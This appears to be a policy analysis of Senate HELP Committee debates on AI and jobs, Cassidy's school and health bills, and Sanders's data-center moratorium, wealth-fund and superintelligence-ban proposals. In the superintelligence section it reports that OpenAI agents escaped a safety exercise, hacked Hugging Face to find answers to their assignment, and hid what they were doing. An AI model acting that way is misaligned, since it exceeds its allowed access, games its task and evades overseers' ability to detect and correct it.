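Two writers at the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, responded within days. Pethokoukis (2025), in *Bernie Sanders' misguided AI jobs panic*, objected that the staff seemed to assume that if AI could do 60 or 70 percent of a job's tasks, 60 or 70 percent of the workers would lose their jobs. He admitted that the method "gets fuzzy" here and that he might have misread it, but his reading fits what the staff published. He also asked ChatGPT to judge the methodology and was pleased by its harsh verdict, though a chatbot's verdict is no better evidence for his case than for Sanders's.

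In *Senator Sanders’ AI Report Ignores the Data on AI and Inequality*, Rinehart (2025) mainly complains that the report lacks context. The economy has about 170 million workers, so the report implies the loss of well over half of all current jobs. Rinehart points out that 4 to 6 million jobs end every month, or 480 to 720 million in a decade, which makes 100 million look like a fifth of normal turnover or less. This comparison is misleading because turnover includes people who quit or retire, whom employers usually replace, while the staff were predicting that the jobs themselves would disappear.

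Rinehart is more persuasive about how fragile such estimates are. In a 2019 review of earlier forecasts, he found that a small change in method cut the predicted job loss from 47 percent to 9 percent. He also cites six studies in which AI tools helped the weakest performers most, in work such as customer support and law, and says the staff should have considered them. Those studies are relevant to inequality among people who keep their jobs, but they don't show how many people will keep them.

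The report's defenders mostly supported its warning without defending the number. Fast Company (2025) called the figure "provocative and contestable" but thought Sanders was right to raise the alarm while the tech industry was working to suppress AI legislation. At a committee hearing three days after the report came out, Schor, the sociologist who had supported the 32-hour week, said that economists' old confidence that growth would re-employ displaced workers "has ended."

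Sanders's staff conceded in the report that "no one knows exactly what will happen," that the analysis had all of ChatGPT's limitations, and that it described one possible future, in which corporations push ahead aggressively. This caveat appears twice in the report but not in the press release from Sanders's office, *Sanders Releases Report on Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers*, which says that AI could replace "up to 97 million jobs." The staff never showed that 97 million was an upper limit. The first news story, Axios' *AI could erase 100 million U.S. jobs, Senate Dem report finds*, mentioned ChatGPT but also left out the caveat.

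Asking an AI model about AI's effects is fairly common in this field. TechEquity's *AI & Jobs* reviews 28 of the studies the press cites most. Thirteen found that AI is causing or will cause large job losses, and more than half of those used an AI model.

### Jobs and AI in 2026

Losing 97 million jobs in ten years would average 9.7 million a year. Nothing like that has happened so far. Unemployment was 4.1 percent in October 2026, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). This does not refute the forecast, which runs to 2035, since the losses could come late, but the job market would have to change a lot.

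Announced layoffs have fallen from a year earlier, but employers blame a growing share of them on AI. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, gives monthly figures from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. Employers announced 75,321 cuts in November, up 71 percent from October, and 692,510 in the year to date, down 41 percent from a year earlier. CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same data, lists 20,992 cuts blamed on AI in November and 142,393 in the first eleven months, up 160 percent from the year before. The employers blaming AI in November included insurers and consumer goods makers as well as technology companies. Procter & Gamble, for example, plans to cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030.

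Ten years of AI layoffs at the 2026 rate would total about 1.6 million. Challenger's count misses cuts that employers never announce and vacancies they never fill. It may also include cuts that had little to do with AI, because it records the reasons employers give, and adopting AI sounds better to investors than falling sales. Challenger and the labor-data firm Lightcast say in Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) that a company's plan has to name the work AI will change. Few of the statements that Sanders's staff collected are that specific.

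The best evidence of harm concerns young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used monthly records up to September 2025 from ADP, the largest US payroll company. They found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16 percent relative to less exposed work, after controlling for company-wide shocks. Experienced workers' employment held steady. The losses were concentrated in occupations where AI automates tasks instead of assisting people, and they remained when the researchers left out technology firms. These figures come from the paper's November 2025 version, which was revised in August 2026.

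Other researchers have looked for the same damage in unemployment data and not found it. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined federal survey data for June, July and August 2026, when new graduates were looking for work. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump compared with earlier summers, or rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but didn't count as unemployed raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026. An October 2026 analysis by the Yale Budget Lab also found no clear link between AI and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). The lab had reached much the same conclusion five days before Sanders released his report,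 according to beSpacific's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025).

These results can all be true, because a company that stops hiring juniors lays nobody off, and graduates who can't get an exposed job may take another one. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, suggest that AI may be slowing hiring rather than raising unemployment. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has found tentative evidence of slower hiring at ages 22 to 25, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Growth Cools as Research Flags Slower Hiring for Young Workers* (2026). Cassidy's white paper had predicted roughly this kind of attrition. AI could also affect pay. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, found weaker real wage growth in the occupations that use AI most, and no detectable effect on employment. That conflicts with the payroll study, which found that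 employment adjusted much more than pay.

### The remedies

The Senate HELP Committee minority staff proposed a long list of remedies, most of which would change who gets the income from technology:

- Shorter hours: a 32-hour week with no loss of pay, and overtime rights for workers who now lack them, such as teachers and truckers.
- Ownership and board seats: large companies would give workers at least 20 percent of their stock over ten years and let them elect at least 45 percent of the board. Workers laid off because of AI would receive severance in shares.
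- Union law: employers would have to recognize a union once a majority of workers signed cards, and to stay neutral during organizing campaigns. Congress would repeal the 1947 Taft-Hartley Act, which restricts strikes.
- Layoff reporting: the federal law that requires advance notice of mass layoffs would cover smaller ones, and companies would have to report when automation was the reason.
- Taxes: a "robot tax" on AI and automation would pay for help to displaced workers. Companies would also lose the right to write off equipment faster than it wears out, which the staff expected to raise about $1.5 trillion over ten years.

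The staff also called for better unemployment insurance, a $17 minimum wage, paid leave, pensions for all workers and a ban on stock buybacks.

Most of these proposals don't depend on the estimate of 97 million jobs. Sanders had introduced the 32-hour week a year and a half earlier. The case for it, for worker ownership and for stronger unions rests on the staff's claim that since 1973 productivity has risen 150 percent and corporate profits more than 370 percent, while the average worker's real weekly pay has fallen by nearly $30. Someone who accepts that account could support these measures even if AI destroyed no jobs, and a ChatGPT estimate probably wouldn't persuade anyone who rejects it.

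The robot tax and the expansion of unemployment insurance depend on the estimate most, because Congress would need to know roughly how many people will lose their jobs before deciding how much to raise and spend. Rinehart doubts that anyone can define a robot well enough to tax it. Factories use programmable controllers, for instance, on lines where people still run the machines and check the products. Ending the fast write-offs would avoid some of this difficulty, since the tax code already defines them, but it would also raise the cost of equipment that doesn't replace workers. Both tax measures would go to the Finance Committee.

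Doubts about the 97 million figure strengthen the case for layoff reporting more than the case for any other proposal. If nobody knows how many jobs AI is taking, there is good reason to make employers report it. But the reports would depend on companies' honesty, and a company could still blame AI for cuts it made for other reasons.

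## What Cassidy and Sanders have proposed on AI, 2025 to 2026

Cassidy became chair in January 2025. He held a full committee hearing on AI on October 9 of that year, three days after Sanders released the jobs report. Cassidy's measures since then have been narrow, mostly about children and schools. Sanders has moved from protecting workers to trying to control the technology itself. In September 2026 he introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at most mental work.

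### The hearing of October 9, 2025

Cassidy titled the hearing "AI's Potential to Support Patients, Workers, Children, and Families" and began with AI's potential benefits. In his prepared remarks, published by the Senate HELP Committee as *Chair Cassidy Delivers Remarks During Hearing on AI's Impact on American Families*, he said AI was speeding up clinical trials and reducing hospital paperwork. The Trump administration had just put $50 million into AI research on childhood cancer, and the FDA had begun using AI in its reviews of trial plans.

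Cassidy accepted that AI would disrupt the workforce, but said "it does not have to be a bad disruption." He said that some jobs might be lost, that many people predicted AI would create even more, and that the government should train Americans for them. He did not mention Sanders's report in these remarks or say whose predictions he meant. The minority staff had counted only the jobs that might disappear, and Cassidy gave no number for new jobs, so neither gave the committee a net figure.

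On regulation, Cassidy repeated the main point of his white paper, that "a one-size-fits-all approach will not work," but added that "something is needed." In 2023 he had mostly asked questions, but now he said that government should "absolutely" protect privacy, families and children, and that there should be safeguards "between AI and workers." He didn't explain what the safeguards for workers would be, which is what Sanders would most want to know.

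Five witnesses testified, according to jgalvan (2025), writing for the Association for Career and Technical Education. Russ Altman, a Stanford professor of bioengineering and medicine, described how AI helps with diagnosis, scheduling and paperwork and leaves staff more time for other work. John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute wanted better retraining programs, and he wanted the Education Department and the National Science Foundation to work with colleges, nonprofits and developers to test AI platforms rigorously. The other witnesses were Harriet Pearson of the consultancy Axia Advisory; Juliet Schor, the sociologist who had supported Sanders's 32-hour week; and Carlos Aramayo, who leads a Boston local of the hotel and food service union UNITE HERE. No union had testified at the 2023 hearing on AI and work.

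Schor's evidence was the hardest to reconcile with Cassidy's position. Retraining helps people only if jobs are available when they finish, and she doubted that growth would still create those jobs. If she is right, Congress would also have to share out the remaining work or income, but if Cassidy is right about new jobs, training may be most of what workers need. Bailey's proposal is useful in either case, because a school or job center needs to know whether a platform teaches anything before paying for it.

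In a written statement, the American Hospital Association praised AI for reading scans and drafting notes, but told the committee that commercial insurers' use of AI had made inappropriate denials of care worse. It wanted clinicians to review care recommendations independently. The association has a financial interest, since hospitals lose money when insurers refuse to pay, but its complaint matches what Christine Huberty had told senators about her client Jim. Jim's insurer had human reviewers too, so the remedy depends on the review being independent.

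### Cassidy on chatbots and children

Cassidy's strongest language was about chatbots. He entered Megan Garcia's testimony into the record. She had told a Judiciary subcommittee the month before that chatbots manipulated and "sexually groomed" her son before he killed himself. Cassidy called this "heartbreaking and unacceptable." He and Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican who chaired that subcommittee, wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Character.AI and Google's parent company, Alphabet, calling for stronger safeguards for children.

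A letter from two senators has no legal force, so a company that replies but changes nothing doesn't break the law. But the letter can embarrass or warn the company, and a committee chair can follow it with a hearing or, if the committee agrees, a subpoena.

The case is also difficult for the sector-by-sector approach. A teenager who talks to a companion chatbot at home isn't a patient, a student in class or an employee, so the laws on medical devices, schools and workplaces mostly don't apply. Consumer protection law comes closest, and in the Senate the Commerce Committee largely handles it. The white paper allowed for new laws where existing ones could not be adapted, and chatbots for children look like a good candidate for such a law.

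### Cassidy's school bills

Cassidy has two bills on AI in schools, which are clearly within HELP's jurisdiction. The RAISE Act covers the AI curricula that states adopt. The LIFE with AI Act covers student data and parents' control over AI in their children's education.

Federal law limits what a bill like the RAISE Act can do. Congress has long barred the Education Department from dictating what schools teach, and states and districts choose their own curricula. The federal government can still pay for new courses, publish guidance or ask states to consider adding AI to their standards. This limited role suits Cassidy, whose white paper proposed no federal rule for classrooms. It also means students in a state with little interest in AI might see no change.

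The LIFE with AI Act addresses student privacy, where federal law is older and has more gaps. The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974 lets parents see their children's school records and generally requires their consent before a school shares those records with anyone else. But a school may share records with a software company without asking parents if the company does work that school staff would otherwise do and the school controls how it uses the records. Schools can use this exception for an AI tutor, which may collect a child's mistakes, questions and essays every day. Parents can't sue under the 1974 law, and the Education Department's main penalty is to withhold federal money from the school, which would hurt the students too. Giving parents more control will therefore achieve little unless the new rules also cover software companies and carry a penalty that officials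 are willing to use.

If a teacher builds a lesson around an AI tutor and three parents refuse consent, someone has to prepare another lesson for their children. Parents might agree just to spare their child the trouble. Limits on what a company may do with the data would protect those children too, regardless of what their parents signed.

### Health data and the FDA

In 2026, the committee came closest to the white paper's health agenda with a privacy bill. On July 30 it backed legislation on data from wearable health technology, according to Roll Call's *CDC, public health preparedness nominees advance in Senate* (2026). These devices can record heart rhythms and sleep for companies that HIPAA, the medical privacy law, often doesn't cover. Cassidy asked in 2023 whether Congress should protect such data, and the committee has now voted to do so for at least one type of product, though its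 vote only sends the bill to the full Senate.

The white paper also found that FDA reviews a medical device at a single point in time, though developers may keep changing its software. Any remedy is more likely to come first from FDA. In October 2026 the AHA sent the agency recommendations on possible frameworks for regulating products that use generative AI. Such work fits Cassidy's preference for relying on existing agencies. But he also faulted the legal definition of a medical device and the exemptions in the law, which only Congress can change.

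### Sanders on data centers and public ownership

Sanders told the Senate on February 25, 2026 that AI and robotics had begun "the most profound technological revolution in world history," according to the Congressional Record. A month later he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, proposed to stop companies from building data centers, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI.

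Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* on March 25, 2026, and the Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee. The bill would pause new AI data centers and upgrades to existing ones until Congress passed a law protecting the public from the dangers of AI. It would also restrict exports of advanced chips to countries without similar protections, since companies might otherwise build the same centers abroad.

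Sanders said he feared that Congress was "totally unprepared" for the changes already under way, as Noor reports in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*. The bill's moratorium on new datacenters would give Congress time and pressure the industry, which could build again only once Congress had passed safety rules. But the bill sets no end date, so the moratorium could last for years if Congress stayed deadlocked, as it has on most AI legislation.

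The Data Center Coalition, the industry's lobby, objected that a moratorium would restrict internet capacity, raise costs for families, deprive towns of billions in tax revenue and eliminate hundreds of thousands of well-paid jobs, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. The capacity objection is fair, because a shortage of computers would affect hospitals and small businesses as well as AI companies. The jobs claim is less precise, because the bill would not close existing centers. Outside construction, most of the lost jobs would be ones that companies had not yet created.

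In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Sanders's office responded to the industry by quoting its leaders. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause if other companies and countries also paused. Dario Amodei of Anthropic was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on a similar condition. These remarks support Sanders's claim that the danger is real, but not a moratorium in one country, because both men's support depended on what others did.

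In June 2026 Sanders proposed the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares. The government would hold the shares in a fund that Sanders estimates would be worth $7 trillion, according to Beecher Local's *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies* (2026). UPI (2026) reports that the tax would apply to AI companies with annual revenue of $200 million or more, and that a commission nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate would manage the fund. The fund would pay out 5 percent a year, or more than $1,000 to each American.

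The arithmetic works if the $7 trillion is right:

0.05 × $7 trillion = $350 billion a year

$350 billion / 340 million people ≈ $1,030 each

But the payment would depend on the price of AI stocks. If their price fell by half, the payment would too, to about $515. Many fast-growing companies also pay shareholders little or nothing, so the commission might have to sell some of its shares each year to raise the cash.

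This proposal follows from the jobs report, which called for large companies to give their workers at least 20 percent of their stock. Unlike employee stock, a public fund would also pay people who never get hired, but $1,000 a year would be far less than a wage.

Critics called the idea "nutty" and warned that it would push AI companies abroad. A company can't escape a one-time tax by leaving after it has paid, but it could try to leave while Congress debated the bill. The tax could also reach new companies once they grew large enough, which would give founders a reason to start their companies abroad.

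### The bill to ban superintelligence

On September 3, 2026, Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced Sanders's most far-reaching proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. They introduced it on September 23. Earlier that summer, more than a thousand of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were looking for answers to their assignment and tried to hide what they were doing, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's Senate office.

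The bill would permanently ban building or deploying superintelligence. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill defines superintelligence as either a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or any system that could devise and execute a scheme to destroy humanity or strip it of power.

The first definition seems to have narrowed in September. An early summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. To replace staff, an employer needs a machine only as good as they are. Under the later wording, companies could eventually build such a machine with federal approval, so the ban would not prevent the job losses that Sanders's staff had predicted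 a year earlier.

Officials could not safely test a system against the second definition by letting it try. The bill therefore also covers what Casar called "superintelligence precursor characteristics," according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, and modify the system's own functions. Roll Call describes a ban on systems that show these characteristics, while Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign for the department to watch. A strict ban on systems capable of deception might cover models that companies use today, since OpenAI's agents had already tried to conceal their cheating.

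The bill would impose a pause on other advanced systems trained with 10^25 or more computing operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing 400 trillion operations a second, would take about 29 days to reach that total. The European Union's AI Act uses the same threshold to identify models that may pose systemic risks. The threshold is low for 2026, since outside estimates put OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, at about twice that amount. Casar stressed that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs. Many specialized medical models need far less computing, but the pause would stop the leading companies from developing new general-purpose models.

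The pause would begin immediately and end when a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Senators who oppose AI could therefore prolong the pause by refusing to confirm the department's leaders or fund its staff.

Once the pause ended, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit a plan before development and get final approval before releasing the system publicly. The department would monitor systems for dangerous capabilities, supervise the removal of those capabilities, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face what Sanders calls the "corporate death penalty," which MeriTalk describes as forced dissolution and loss of the charter.

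Cassidy wrote in 2023 that there should be no federal department of software, and the proposed department is close to the kind he opposed. His objection to one set of rules for very different products is weaker here, because the department would regulate a few very large models before anyone had decided how to use them. The agencies Cassidy prefers mostly examine products that already have a purpose, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in the laboratory when they escaped.

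### Objections and support

The most serious objection is that if American companies stop and Chinese ones continue, the United States loses its lead and the world may get superintelligence anyway. President Trump told the United Nations that week that "whoever wins superintelligence wins," and some in the technology industry oppose a compulsory pause at home without an international agreement. Casar replied that no other industry regulates itself according to its own tolerance for risk. This is a good argument against voluntary promises, but it doesn't address the objection about China.

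Sanders gave a better answer when he told Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, that Ronald Reagan had negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev and that "we can do that again now." The bill would direct the new department and the State Department to seek international agreements. But Reagan kept building and deploying missiles while he negotiated, whereas Sanders's pause would start before any treaty existed. Inspectors can also count missiles more easily than they can find a training run. Representative Ro Khanna of California, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, called that week for an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards, which may be a more realistic first step.

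Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games." Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, said Sanders and Casar deserved credit for taking the risk seriously, but he wanted "a more measured approach."

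Amodei said in September that the industry must slow down, and fellow chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*. Senators of both parties still expected no AI bill to advance. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said Congress never acts "until we have a holy heck moment."

The ban had no bill number when Roll Call reported on it. Its subject falls under the Commerce Committee or Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, which handles the organization of the executive branch. The wealth fund is a tax, so it belongs with Finance. So although Sanders is the senior member on HELP's Democratic side, none of his three main AI bills of 2026 fits the committee's list of subjects. Any of the two senators' bills that Congress has not passed when its term ends on January 3, 2027 will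 lapse and have to be reintroduced.

### Who will lead the committee in 2027

Cassidy is leaving the Senate. In a post on November 3, 2026, he congratulated Senator-elect Letlow, who won his Louisiana seat (Votewiser, *Bill Cassidy LA Republican Senator*). Democrats won the Senate majority in the same elections (Hallas, 2026, *Rand Paul eyes top spot on Senate health committee*), so Sanders, as ranking member, is in line to chair HELP again from January 2027.

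In October, Republicans had no obvious successor to Cassidy, according to *Republican leadership of Senate health panel in doubt* (Lim, 2026). Rand Paul of Kentucky wants the position, and Lisa Murkowski of Alaska has also sought it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Lisa Murkowski vying to replace Bill Cassidy on Senate health panel*. The choice could affect what Sanders can pass, because Murkowski sometimes votes with Democrats, while Paul generally opposes new federal regulation of business.

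As chair, Sanders will be able to call hearings on superintelligence, but he will have more power over his older proposals. Shorter hours, union rights and requirements to report layoffs caused by automation all fall under labor law, which HELP writes. With a Democratic majority, he could get such bills through the committee without Republican votes. Most of them would then need 60 votes on the Senate floor and President Trump's signature.
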